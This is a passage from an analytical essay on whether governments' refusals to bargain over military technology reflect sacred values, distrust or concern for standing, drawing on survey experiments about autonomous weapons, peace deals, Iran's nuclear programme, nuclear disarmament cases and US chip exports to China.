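The most direct test is to make a larger offer and see how the party reacts. A party with a sacred value should respond with the outrage that Tetlock and colleagues observed, while a party that is bargaining should say what it would accept. However, anger is easy to fake, and a party may be angry because the offer was insultingly low. A counter-offer can also mislead. A government that responds to an offer of money by asking for an apology, or for the return of a holy site, may be proposing to exchange one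 sacred value for another and still be unwilling to accept any amount of money. Because an offer can harden a refusal, it makes sense to try this test last.

### Public opposition to "killer robots"

Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons use public opinion as one of their main arguments, citing the Martens Clause in the laws of war, which rules out methods contrary to the "dictates of public conscience". Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* reports opposition from 37 percent of respondents in India, 52 percent in the United States and 60 percent in China. In a 2020 Ipsos survey, about two-thirds of opponents said that such weapons would cross a moral line. Ipsos did not ask whether opponents would change their minds if the weapons worked well, so this objection sounds like a true constraint but may not be one.

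In a survey experiment published in 2016, the political scientist Michael Horowitz found that opposition to autonomous weapons weakened considerably when they were more useful to the military than the alternatives. His colleague Charli Carpenter objected in Duck of Minerva's *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016) that he had tested only arguments in the weapons' favour, such as saving soldiers' lives, and left out those that her own survey had found to increase opposition, including civilian deaths and malfunctions. Horowitz replied in Duck of Minerva's *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016) that simple polls are also flawed, because someone who opposes all weapons will also oppose autonomous ones.

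A later experiment avoids that flaw by making people choose between two armed drones. In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023) asked 999 Americans to imagine a United Nations force about to strike a suspected insurgent camp in a Nigerian village. The commander could send a drone whose human pilot picks the target, or an autonomous one. Respondents read versions of the story that differed in how likely each drone was to mistake civilians for insurgents.

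When the story did not compare the risks, 7 percent chose the autonomous drone. When it described the risks as equal, the odds of choosing that drone doubled, which implies a share of about 13 percent. When the autonomous drone was slightly less likely to hit civilians, the odds rose another tenfold, bringing the share to roughly 61 percent. When it was much less likely to hit them, the share was about 66 percent, but this last increase was not statistically significant.

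About a third of respondents therefore still chose the human pilot even though the pilot was much more likely to kill civilians by mistake. At most, roughly that share of these Americans would refuse the autonomous drone however accurate it became, since a still larger advantage might have persuaded some of them. But support rose only a little when the drone went from slightly safer to much safer, which suggests that many of the remaining opponents wanted something other than more accuracy. Some may also not have believed the figures. In a separate survey of 300 people who saw no figures, the average estimate of the risk of misidentification was 55 percent for the autonomous drone and 37 percent for the piloted one.

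Those who refused also had a good alternative, because a human pilot could carry out the strike. The experiment cannot show what they would do if the only alternative were losing a battle. Part of Carpenter's criticism also applies, since no version made the autonomous drone the riskier option.

Most of the people who switched may not have treated autonomy as an ordinary good to be traded, because in return they got fewer civilian deaths, and many would consider civilian lives sacred too. *Morally opposed?* (Horowitz and Maxey, 2026) found in two American surveys that moral conviction about autonomous weapons is common, but that some attitudes depend on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians. Someone convinced that armies must spare civilians can oppose an inaccurate weapon absolutely and still support an accurate one. The written comments in the drone experiment fit this. In the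 version without risk figures, most people who chose the piloted drone explained that a human would make fewer mistakes, although one wrote that killing "needs to be done by human hands". An experiment that offered a cheaper drone instead of a safer one would better test for a taboo trade-off.

Research on other weapons suggests that some aversion would remain even if people had perfect information. Allison, Herzog and Sukin presented 1,046 Americans with hypothetical military strikes that varied at random in expected civilian casualties, effectiveness and type of weapon (*Too brutal for war*, 2026). Casualties mattered most, but respondents still disliked chemical, biological and nuclear weapons when casualties and effectiveness were the same. They often preferred a deadlier or less effective strike with a weapon they found more acceptable. The experiment did not include autonomous weapons,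 which have no comparable history of use and prohibition.

The American results seem to carry over to other countries. In *Mind over Metal*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues ran a similar experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports that information about the risk of hitting the wrong target had similar effects in all four countries, and that whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Chinese respondents were more supportive of using autonomous weapons overall.

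People's refusals also appear to be narrow. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to destroying enemy units without human intervention. Respondents in every country found the last of these least acceptable. The survey also measured principled opposition by asking whether people agreed with statements such as that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. People who scored high on this measure were less willing to accept fully autonomous killing, but they were not broadly more hostile to military AI across the six uses. Their principle is about who decides to kill, so it does not cover most of what an army does with AI.

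A negotiator can learn little about the other tests from these surveys. Respondents lose nothing by giving an absolute answer, and Blair and colleagues' list experiments dealt with chemical and, in an extension, nuclear weapons rather than AI. But the accuracy results make public opposition an uncertain basis for a permanent ban. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka expect the public to support autonomous weapons if the weapons become better than humans at telling soldiers from civilians. They advise campaigners to argue that automated killing is wrong in itself as well as prone to error, because better technology would remove only the second objection.

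## Whether payments and sanctions move a party that refuses

When a government refuses to give up a weapon, the other side usually offers more or threatens to punish it. The main evidence that either response can backfire comes from surveys about land and nuclear technology, not AI. Psychologists asked Israelis, Palestinians and Iranians to judge offers of money for concessions on these issues.

### Peace deals with money added

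In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (2007), Ginges, Atran and colleagues put hypothetical peace deals to 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. Half of the students identified with Hamas or its smaller ally, Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All the participants opposed the compromises in the deals, but the researchers classed a participant as holding a sacred value only if they also said their people should never accept the compromise, however great the benefit. Among the settlers, 46 percent held a sacred value about land. Among the students, 54 percent held one about both Jerusalem and the refugees' right of return, and roughly 80 percent of the refugees held one about the right of return.

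Each survey contained two experiments. In each, a random third of participants judged a basic deal, another third judged the same deal with an added benefit, and the rest judged it with a symbolic concession from the other side instead. Every deal would have created a Palestinian state beside Israel.

| Participants | Their side's compromise | Added benefit | Symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
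| Students | Recognise the Jewish people's sacred right to Israel | $1 billion a year for 10 years | Israel recognises the Palestinians' right to a state and apologises |
| Students | Give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | $1,000 a year per family for 10 years | Israel renounces its sacred right to the West Bank |
| Settlers | Give up 99 percent of the West Bank | $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians renounce the right of return |
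| Settlers | Recognise the right of return but admit no refugees | Peace and prosperity | Palestinians recognise the Jewish people's right to the land |
| Refugees | Give up the right of return | $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel renounces its sacred right to the West Bank |
| Refugees | Recognise the Jewish people's right to Israel and settle only in Palestine | Peace and prosperity | Israel symbolically recognises the right of return |

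The added benefit made students and settlers without a sacred value less angry and less supportive of violent opposition, as an economist would expect. It made those with a sacred value angrier and more supportive of violence, and refugees with a sacred value reacted the same way. This happened even when the benefit was a life free of war, so people were not simply offended by the mention of cash.

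Symbolic concessions reduced the hostility of people with sacred values. Among students, the odds of intense anger and disgust fell by about half, as did the odds among refugees of feeling joy at news of a suicide attack. Intense support for violence among settlers fell by about three-quarters. The concessions did not make people more confident that anyone would carry out the deal, so better prospects of peace do not explain the change.

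These experiments measured outrage among people who were already opposed, and found that a payment can make them angrier. That could matter a great deal to a leader trying to win domestic support for an agreement. But the experiments do not show that a payment turns supporters into opponents, or that the refugees would have accepted the basic deal if nobody had mentioned money.

### Forty billion dollars for Iran's nuclear programme

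A military AI programme may be only a few years old, so Iran's nuclear programme is a closer comparison than Jerusalem, which has been holy for many centuries. Iran's leaders had turned the nuclear programme into a matter of national rights within a few years. In the first experiment about it, in 2009, 75 Iranians, nearly all of them graduates, answered an online survey in English. They judged a deal in which Iran would give up its nuclear programme and the United States would drastically cut its military aid to Israel. For half of them, the deal also included $40 billion from the European Union.

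Only eight participants held the programme sacred, and they were divided between two versions of the deal. Those whose version included the payment predicted more anger and less approval among Iranians than the others did, but with so few people this is very weak evidence. *Iranian Nukes* (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2010) also points out that the survey did not distinguish between protecting nuclear energy and protecting nuclear weapons. If participants cared only about energy, a negotiator could still offer material incentives for giving up weapons.

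In *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program* (2010), Dehghani, Atran and colleagues tested payments and sanctions separately in a larger survey, this time in Farsi. In the energy experiment, 1,418 Iranians read that Iran would give up its nuclear energy programme and surrender its facilities to the United Nations, and that Israel would do the same. One group read only this. A second group also read that the United Nations would pay Iran $40 billion, and a third that it would impose additional sanctions if Iran refused. Participants rated on a six-point scale how much they approved of the deal and how angry they thought it would make Iranians.

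Fourteen percent of participants, or 193 people, held the energy programme sacred. They approved of the deal less, and expected more anger, when it came with a payment or a threat. Dehghani and colleagues found no significant difference between the payment and threat groups, so they combined them and compared them with the group that read the deal alone. The published analysis therefore does not show whether the payment or the threat had a significant effect on its own.

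A separate group of 579 Iranians took part in the weapons experiment, which was otherwise identical. Of these, 75 (13 percent) held a weapons programme sacred. They also approved of the deals less than other participants did, but adding a payment or a threat did not significantly change their approval or the anger they expected.

In both experiments, the payment also failed to raise approval among people without a sacred value. This may be a bigger problem for a negotiator than the backfire effect, since these people made up more than four-fifths of each sample. They may have thought $40 billion, roughly $500 per Iranian, was too little, or doubted that it would arrive. They may also have cared mostly about the promise that Israel would disarm too, which was in every version of the deal.

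### How strong the evidence is

The evidence that approval dropped in the energy experiment is statistically weak. The *p* value of 0.041 comes from a one-tailed test, which counts only a change in the predicted direction. The usual two-tailed test would give about 0.08, above the conventional threshold of 0.05. The evidence for a rise in expected anger is stronger, with a two-tailed *p* of 0.013, but it measures what participants thought other Iranians would feel.

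The evidence for a contrast between energy and weapons is weaker still. An effect that is significant in one experiment and not in another may be the same size in both, especially when the second has far fewer participants. The weapons experiment had only 75 holders spread over three deals, or about 25 in each group. Dehghani and colleagues tested whether the backfire effect differed between the experiments and found no significant difference, with *p* values of 0.55 for approval and 0.067 for anger. These results are too weak to conclude that Iranians would sell a weapons programme more readily than an energy programme, although participants considered energy more important for national respect and as a religious duty.

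The participants were also unrepresentative. They came from email lists and advertisements on Iranian websites, 83 percent were men, and in the energy experiment 44 percent lived abroad. Across the two experiments, sacred values were more common inside Iran (15 percent) than outside it (10 percent), and in rural provinces than in Tehran and Isfahan, so a representative sample would probably have included more people who held them.

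Nobody in these surveys stood to gain or lose anything, but there is some evidence that stated refusals carry over to real money. *Religion, group threat and sacred values* (Sheikh, Ginges and colleagues, 2012) describes an earlier experiment in which Gregory Berns and others asked people whether they would switch sides on a statement for a sum of money. Those who said they would not were much less willing to auction off their position for an actual payment. However, the statements included preferences such as "I am a Mac", and someone who refuses a few dollars to change one of those may still accept billions to limit a weapons programme.

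No independent team seems to have replicated the backfire effect of payments. Sheikh and colleagues cite seven publications in its support, and every one has Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran or Douglas Medin among its authors. In the experiments, people rated imaginary deals, but *What Sustains Wars*, a recent restatement by the same school, takes the claim much further. It warns that buying off or punishing would-be extremists could well backfire and that business-like negotiations over intractable conflicts would probably fail.

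In *Topology of a Gordian Knot*, Assouline and Trager (2015) surveyed a representative sample of Palestinians and found that approval of the same settlement depended strongly on whether it was described as a negotiating defeat for Israel. This supports the finding that symbols can move people, but it does not test payments. In *Contested Ground*, Manekin, Grossman and Mitts (2018) used survey experiments in Israel and found that many Jewish Israelis, including voters for centrist parties, value the West Bank for reasons unrelated to its material worth. But in the first study of Chen's *Violation of Sacredness and Violence* (2017), people were no more likely to support a war after an attack on a sacred site than after one on a military site.

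Leaders, not members of the public, sign treaties. Atran and Axelrod interviewed Israeli and Palestinian leaders in early 2007 and found that they responded to offers much as their publics did. Musa Abu Marzouk, the deputy chairman of Hamas, rejected peace without a right of return, and did so more emphatically when the offer included American aid: "No, we do not sell ourselves for any amount". But the leaders saw a symbolic concession only as a condition for opening serious talks, which would also have to address material issues. Abu Marzouk said an apology mattered, but "only as a beginning", because Palestinians had lost houses and land. These interviews are weak evidence of what the same leaders would do in private negotiations, because politicians have good reason to sound incorruptible when they speak to researchers.

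### Polls on real sanctions

Material offers do not seem to offend Iranians in general. In August 2015, 76 percent approved of that year's nuclear deal, in which Iran accepted limits on its programme in return for relief from sanctions, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Majority of Iranians Oppose Development of Nuclear Weapons*. By December 2019, after the United States had left the deal and restored its sanctions, approval had fallen to 42 percent. The deal had let Iran keep enriching uranium. When pollsters described one that would end enrichment permanently and allow inspections at any time, 73 percent said they would reject it even in return for relief from most American sanctions.

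In GAMAAN's online poll, *Iranians' Attitudes Toward International Relations* (2021), 55 percent said that Iran should suspend enrichment to get the sanctions lifted, and 27 percent wanted to continue despite them. Some Iranians may be more candid online than on the telephone, which could explain part of the difference between the two polls. But the questions also differed. A suspension is reversible, so a person could consistently support it and reject a permanent end to enrichment.

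Sanctions may also rally people around their government. Farzanegan and Gholipour (2026) compared Iranian answers to the World Values Survey in 2005, before international sanctions, with answers in 2020, under sanctions. The share who gave priority to strong defence forces rose from 13 to 35 percent, and the share with a great deal of confidence in the armed forces rose from 21 to 70 percent. Confidence in the civilian government and parliament hardly changed. These figures are consistent with such an effect, but two surveys cannot separate the effect of sanctions from that of other events in those 15 years, including wars in neighbouring countries.

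In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites during a twelve-day war. That autumn, Gallagher, Mohseni and Ramsay (2025) surveyed 1,000 Iranians by telephone for *Iranian Public Opinion Soon After the Twelve-Day War*. For the first time, a slim majority (51 percent) wanted atomic bombs as well as nuclear power, up from 36 percent in 2022. Most of that rise came before the war, as the figure was already 47 percent by October 2024. After the bombing, 84 percent wanted to rebuild or expand the nuclear programme, but a year earlier 80 percent had predicted they would want this if the United States attacked. The bombing seems to have hardened opinion only a little, perhaps because views were already firm.

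The same poll suggests that distrust may also explain refusal. Three-quarters of respondents thought that President Trump had used negotiations to gain time for the attack. About the same share wanted assurances against another attack before Iran considered meeting European demands to avert United Nations sanctions. These respondents may hold nothing sacred and refuse because they expect the other side to break its word.

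### Libya, Ukraine and North Korea

Governments have exchanged nuclear capabilities for material benefits. Ukraine inherited about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, although Moscow kept control of the launch codes. The Ukrainian parliament at first agreed to give up only part of the arsenal and demanded compensation and security guarantees. In January 1994, Russia promised fuel for Ukraine's power reactors in return for the uranium in the warheads, and the United States promised aid for dismantling the weapons. That December, in the Budapest Memorandum, Russia, the United States and Britain pledged to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it.

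The last warheads left Ukraine in 1996. The 1994 memorandum gave Ukraine assurances but did not oblige anyone to defend it. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Days before the invasion, President Volodymyr Zelensky warned that Ukraine would have the right to doubt the whole bargain if it received no security in return.

In December 2003, after months of secret talks with American and British officials, Muammar Qaddafi announced that Libya would end its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. Libya handed over centrifuges, uranium and a warhead design, all bought from the smuggling network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, but it was still far from producing a bomb. The United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006. Analysts disagree about how much Qaddafi wanted an end to sanctions and how much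 he feared an invasion like the one that had just toppled Saddam Hussein in Iraq. In 2011 NATO aircraft supported a rebellion against him, and rebels killed him that October.

In March 2011, while Libya was being bombed, North Korea's foreign ministry described Libya's earlier disarmament as a trick to leave the country defenceless. Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, made much the same point that month, contrasting Iran with Libya's ruler, who had packed up his nuclear equipment and handed it to the West. When John Bolton, the American national security adviser, proposed a "Libya model" for North Korea in 2018, its government reacted furiously.

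Under the Agreed Framework of 1994, North Korea accepted payment for restraint. It froze its plutonium production at Yongbyon in return for 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year and a promise of two power reactors. Inspectors monitored the freeze for about eight years, but the reactors fell far behind schedule and North Korea secretly worked on enriching uranium, another route to a bomb. The deal collapsed in 2002, and North Korea tested its first nuclear device in 2006. Years of severe sanctions followed. At a summit in Hanoi in 2019, Kim Jong Un offered to dismantle Yongbyon if the United Nations lifted the main sanctions it had imposed since 2016, but Donald Trump rejected the offer as too little. In 2022 Kim declared the country's nuclear status irreversible and ruled out bargaining over it.

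Governments in all three countries offered to trade parts of a nuclear programme and named what they wanted in return, so their positions at the time were not absolute. None of the cases looks like the backfire effect. The later failures are closer to Powell's commitment problem, in which a state that has disarmed cannot make the others keep their promises. A government that studies Libya and Ukraine and then refuses to give up a military AI system may be making a judgement about enforcement. If so, treating its refusal as a sacred value would lead the other side to offer an apology instead of the guarantee the government wants.

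North Korea's position has also changed over time. It agreed to a nuclear freeze in exchange for concessions in 1994, offered to trade away a single site in 2019 and ruled out any such trade in 2022. By then its arsenal had become larger and more useful, and it had found ways to live with sanctions, so refusing a deal had become a better option than before. The 2022 declaration could therefore express a sacred value, serve as a bargaining tactic or accurately reflect that nobody is offering enough.

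### What the statistics leave out

Three cases are too few to show how often inducements work. In *Delaying Doomsday*, a study of states that gave up nuclear programmes, Mehta (2020) argues that the most promising approach combines rewards and sanctions, backed by the possibility of military force. She also finds that a change of leader can create an opening. Her argument fits Libya well. The separate effects of rewards and threats are hard to determine, because governments choose inducements to suit the case and tend to offer rewards where they already expect a deal.

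Sanctions have a poor record against nuclear programmes, but *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* argues that this record omits their main effect, which is to deter governments that depend heavily on the United States from ever starting a programme. Since the late 1970s, only insulated, inward-looking regimes have started one, and sanctions are least likely to move those regimes.

Suppose ten governments consider building a nuclear bomb. Six depend on American trade or protection, and the threat of sanctions deters them. The other four start programmes and come under sanctions, and one of them gives up. The usual count includes only the cases where sanctions were imposed, so it gives a success rate of one in four. If all ten would otherwise have built the bomb, the policy has stopped seven of them.

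Experimental evidence from South Korea, an American ally without nuclear weapons, is consistent with this. In December 2020, 73 percent of respondents who read that a South Korean bomb would have no harmful consequences supported building one. Support was 25 percentage points lower among those who read about the economic cost of sanctions, and about 30 points lower among those who read about both sanctions and preventive strikes. More than two in five of this last group still supported building a bomb. The survey did not identify respondents with sacred values, so some of them may have become more supportive without changing the overall result much.

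The same selection may occur with military AI. If a threat to cut off chips or computing services works, it will probably work on governments that have not yet built much. The governments that openly refuse after sanctions begin will mostly be those with their own suppliers or large stockpiles. Their defiance may be sincere, but they also lose little by refusing.

### When a threat softens a refusal and when it hardens one

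Tenbrunsel and colleagues found that negotiators who stood on principle still settled when their best alternative was bad, while Dehghani and colleagues found that threatening to make the alternative worse reduced approval among people with a sacred value. These findings seem to conflict partly because Tenbrunsel's team counted signed agreements while Dehghani's asked how people felt about a deal, and a party can sign an agreement that it resents.

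The source of the pressure also differed. In the logging role-play, the tribe had a bad alternative to a deal because a judge would probably rule against it, and the company had not threatened anyone. In the Iranian experiment, the United Nations attached the sanctions to the deal, so accepting the deal meant submitting to an ultimatum. Submitting can humiliate a party, give it a reputation for weakness or lose it votes.

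A simple model shows how both results can be true. Let *L* be what a government loses overall by making a concession, after counting the deal's other benefits. Let *c* be the harm it will suffer from the threatened sanctions if it refuses, and *h* the cost of being seen to yield. Compared with refusing, the deal is worth −*L* without the threat and

*c* − *h* − *L*

with it. The threat makes the deal less attractive if *h* is larger than *c*, and more attractive if *c* is larger than *h*. It produces an agreement only if *c* is larger than *L* + *h*.

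Suppose a government would lose 10 units of value by conceding on autonomous drones and another 4 by yielding to a threat. Sanctions worth 3 lower the value of the deal from −10 to −11, which is the backfire effect. Sanctions worth 8 raise it to −6, so the government is less opposed but still refuses. Sanctions worth 15 raise it to 1, and the government signs. A party with a lexicographic ranking has no finite *L*, so no trade sanction is large enough.

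Threats are likely to harden a refusal when they add little to existing hardship, as further sanctions on Iran may have seemed to do in 2010, and when the people who decide would lose face by yielding but do not suffer the harm. Dehghani and colleagues found that participants inside Iran expected sanctions to hurt ordinary people more than the government or the Revolutionary Guard. A worse alternative to agreement is likely to soften a refusal when the harm is large, it reaches the people who decide, and they can give way without appearing to obey. Libya met these conditions fairly well in 2003, since Qaddafi had reason to fear for his own survival and negotiated in secret.

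Payments follow the same logic, with the size of the payment in place of *c*, but the insult may grow with the sum, as it did when Atran and Axelrod asked about compensation for the families of suicide bombers. The insult may be smaller if the payment has a justification other than buying consent. Ukraine, for example, received reactor fuel as compensation for the uranium in its warheads, and a parliament could accept this more easily than a fee for disarming.

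The model treats *L* as fixed, but prolonged pressure may raise it. Sheikh and colleagues followed 600 young Palestinians between 2006 and 2011 and found that those who took part in more religious rituals were more likely to hold sacred values about the conflict, particularly if they saw their people as under threat. The finding is a correlation among adolescents in an unusually long conflict. If it holds more widely, sanctions that make a government more willing to compromise this year could leave it facing a less flexible public several years later.

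Sanctions may reflect a refusal to bargain by the side that imposes them. *Belief in territorial indivisibility and public preferences for dispute resolution* reports that people who consider a disputed territory completely indivisible are much less likely to support direct talks, and more likely to support military action, economic sanctions or arbitration by an international organisation. Such a public may value sanctions as an expression of its refusal and object to lifting them, even in return for the concession they were meant to obtain.

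A government that wants to keep *h* low can make its threat in private. Suppose it tells a rival that it will stop exporting AI chips unless the rival keeps its autonomous drones away from a shared border. The rival's leaders can then comply and present the decision as their own. But a private threat is easier to withdraw than a public one, so the rival may not believe it, and *c* counts only to the extent that the rival believes the threat. Announcing the threat makes it more credible, but also makes it more humiliating to yield.

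## Whether the refusal concerns the capability, access to it, or standing

An offer or a threat works only if it affects what the other side is protecting, and a refusal alone seldom shows what that is. A government that will not stop enriching uranium may want fuel for its reactors, the option of building a bomb, or standing as a country allowed to do what its neighbours do. An assured supply of foreign fuel would settle the dispute only if fuel were all the government wanted.

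### Five objects and three tests

A party that refuses a trade-off may be protecting at least five different things. It may want to have a capability, whoever made it. It may want to make the capability itself, so that no supplier can cut it off. It may be content with access to a capability that someone else makes or controls. It may want others to recognise its right to the technology, whether or not it uses it. Or it may want to stay ahead of a rival.

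Three hypothetical offers distinguish most of these motives: a guaranteed supply from abroad, an agreement that everyone will give up the capability, and formal recognition of the party's right, provided the party does not exercise it.

| What the party protects | Would guaranteed supply satisfy it? | Would equal renunciation by all? | Would recognition without exercise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having the capability | Yes, if it can keep what it receives | Sometimes | No |
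| Making it independently | No | Sometimes | No |
| Access to somebody else's | Yes | Sometimes | No |
| Recognition as entitled | No | Yes | Yes |
| A lead over a rival | No | No | No |

If country A simply wants to have autonomous drones, it will accept imported ones that the seller cannot switch off. If it only needs access to drones, it will rent them. A universal ban would suit A if it wants drones only to match its neighbour's fleet, but not if it needs them to patrol a coast. A government that cares about standing objects to a rule that binds it and exempts others, but may accept the same rule once it binds everyone.

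A lead is harder to bargain over because it depends on what the rival has. Let *a* be the party's own capability and *b* its rival's, and let the party value the situation at

*V* = *a* − *λb*,

where *λ* measures how much it minds the rival's strength. If *λ* is 0, the party cares only about its own drones. If *λ* is 1, it cares only about the gap. Suppose A has 100 drones and B has 60. A supplier that offers each of them 50 more gives A nothing it values when *λ* is 1, because the gap stays at 40. Equal renunciation would cost A the whole gap. But if each side scraps 50 drones, the gap is still 40 and both save the upkeep, so a government that wants a lead may accept equal cuts while refusing a ban. When both rivals have a *λ* of 1, no change in their fleets can please both, and the money they save is the only gain they can share.

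These tests are hard to run. A party that turns down a "guaranteed" supply may not believe the guarantee, because governments change and contracts lapse. It may also want several of the five objects at once, or contain people who want different ones.

### Iran's enrichment programme

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need between 3 and 5 percent, and bombs typically use about 90 percent. The same centrifuges can produce both grades, and most of the enrichment work is in the early stages. A country that holds uranium at 60 percent has therefore done nearly all the enrichment work a bomb requires, which shortens the time it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one.

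Iran bases its claim on Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which preserves every member's "inalienable right" to develop and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, without discrimination and in conformity with the treaty's bans on spreading and acquiring nuclear weapons. The article does not mention enrichment. Iran argues that a right to nuclear energy includes a right to make the fuel, while American governments have denied that the treaty confers any right to enrich. In 2006 the United Nations Security Council ordered Iran to suspend enrichment. Iranians can point out that Germany, Japan, Brazil and the Netherlands all enrich uranium without having nuclear weapons, while other countries forbid Iran to do the same.

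Russia built Iran's only nuclear power station, at Bushehr, and supplies its fuel. In 2005 Russia proposed a joint venture to enrich uranium for Iran in Russia, but Iran would not accept this in place of enriching at home. This suggests that Iran wants more than access to fuel, but Iranians also have reasons to distrust foreign supply. In the 1970s the shah's government lent France over $1 billion and took a 10 percent share in Eurodif, a French-led enrichment plant. Iran has never received enriched uranium from the plant, partly because the revolutionary government cancelled the shah's nuclear contracts.

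Iran was once satisfied, for about nine months, to have its right to enrich uranium recognized without using it. In November 2004 it agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend all work related to enrichment. The Europeans accepted in the text that the suspension was "a voluntary confidence building measure and not a legal obligation", so Iran stopped enriching without conceding that it had to. In August 2005 it rejected a European proposal for a long-term settlement based on foreign fuel and restarted part of the work. Iran had only a small pilot plant during this period, so it gave up much less by pausing than it would have a decade later.

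In the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran's negotiators kept uranium enrichment on Iranian soil but traded away most of the country's centrifuges and nearly all of its enriched uranium. Iran cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,000 and put the rest in storage under international seal. It agreed to enrich to no more than 3.67 percent and to keep no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, both for 15 years. In December 2015 it shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia.

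After the United States left the deal in 2018, Iran expanded its programme. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, according to international inspectors. No power reactor needs uranium enriched to that level. Iran may have made it as leverage or as a step towards a bomb, and the material would serve either purpose.

Talks resumed in the spring of 2025, with Oman mediating. American negotiators reportedly proposed a regional consortium that would enrich uranium for Iran and its neighbours, but President Trump then wrote that the United States would not allow any enrichment. Iranian officials were willing to discuss a consortium as long as it enriched inside Iran. Israel attacked Iran two days before the next round of talks was due. A month later Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, told Fox News that the damage had stopped enrichment but that Iran could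 not give it up, because it was an achievement of Iranian scientists and had become a matter of national pride. These reasons concern standing, and they fit the survey evidence that Iranians linked national respect more closely to nuclear energy than to weapons.

The United States also refused to bargain over the amount of enrichment. In 2015 it had negotiated how much uranium Iran could enrich, but it now demanded that Iran enrich none.

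Israel and the United States attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. According to Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026), the parties reached a ceasefire on 8 April, and on 18 June Iran and the United States signed a memorandum on ending the war. It gave them 60 days to agree on the nuclear programme and the removal of sanctions, but the period ended on 17 August without a deal.

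In November, media reported that Qatar and Pakistan were proposing to limit Iranian enrichment to 3.67 percent, the 2015 ceiling. On 15 November, Iran's foreign ministry denied that it was discussing any nuclear details, according to Sputnik's *Iran Has Not Been Holding Talks Concerning Its Nuclear Program Lately* (2026). Iran said the conflict and the American naval blockade must end first. Washington wanted written guarantees that Iran would eliminate its stockpile and never resume enrichment, according to Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared*.

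Araghchi sounded more flexible than his ministry's spokesman. He said the two sides could find a fair formula on enrichment within a wider agreement, and Iran would negotiate over its 60 percent uranium. But The Times of Israel's *Iran's FM sets red line on enriched uranium* (2026) reports that one of his red lines was that the material must not leave the country. The secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council took the same position in RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. On 6 December Araghchi was still offering talks, telling an Arab television channel that the United States could earn Iran's trust by meeting seven Iranian demands, or by taking confidence-building steps that would let technical discussion of those demands begin.

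In 2015 Iran shipped its stockpile abroad and insisted on enriching, whereas in November 2026 its foreign minister, Araghchi, was ready to discuss enrichment and insisted on keeping the stockpile. Distrust would predict this change, since Iran can resume enrichment after suspending it but cannot easily recover uranium it has sent away. Araghchi asked why Iran should sign an agreement that the other side might violate two months later, and recalled that fighting had resumed 15 days after the June memorandum. A wish to keep a route to a bomb would also explain the change, and a government attacked twice in nine months has more reason to want one. A sacred value attached to enrichment itself would not predict Iran's new readiness to discuss it.

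An offer to dilute the 60 percent uranium to reactor grade inside Iran would help tell these motives apart. A government that wanted the bomb option would have to refuse or cheat, while one that objected to surrendering national property to foreigners could accept. Nobody has proposed that Germany, Japan and the others stop enriching too, so whether Iran would stop if they did is untested.

### American chips in China

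China reverses the puzzle, because its government has restricted imports of a technology that its companies want. After the United States imposed export controls in 2022, the chip designer Nvidia made weaker processors that it could still sell to China, including the H20. The Trump administration blocked sales of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. That month Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that the United States wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack". China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip, and Nvidia denied that there were any. In August news organisations reported that Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the H20, especially for government work.

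The H20 was a poor test of motives because several explanations fit its refusal. Buyers might have declined the chip on commercial grounds because it was deliberately weakened. The regulator might have feared that it contained a way to track or disable it. Or the government might have wanted to reserve customers for Chinese manufacturers such as Huawei.

The H200 is a better test because it is much more powerful. Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell it to approved Chinese customers, and the Commerce Department issued the rule in January. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the conditions. Exports to China and Macau cannot exceed half of what American customers buy for domestic use, an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and chips that pass through the country on their way to China incur a 25 percent tariff.

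In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). In August the internet companies ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*, 2026). Beijing was licensing imports case by case, and most of the chips the US allowed each company to buy had to stay outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

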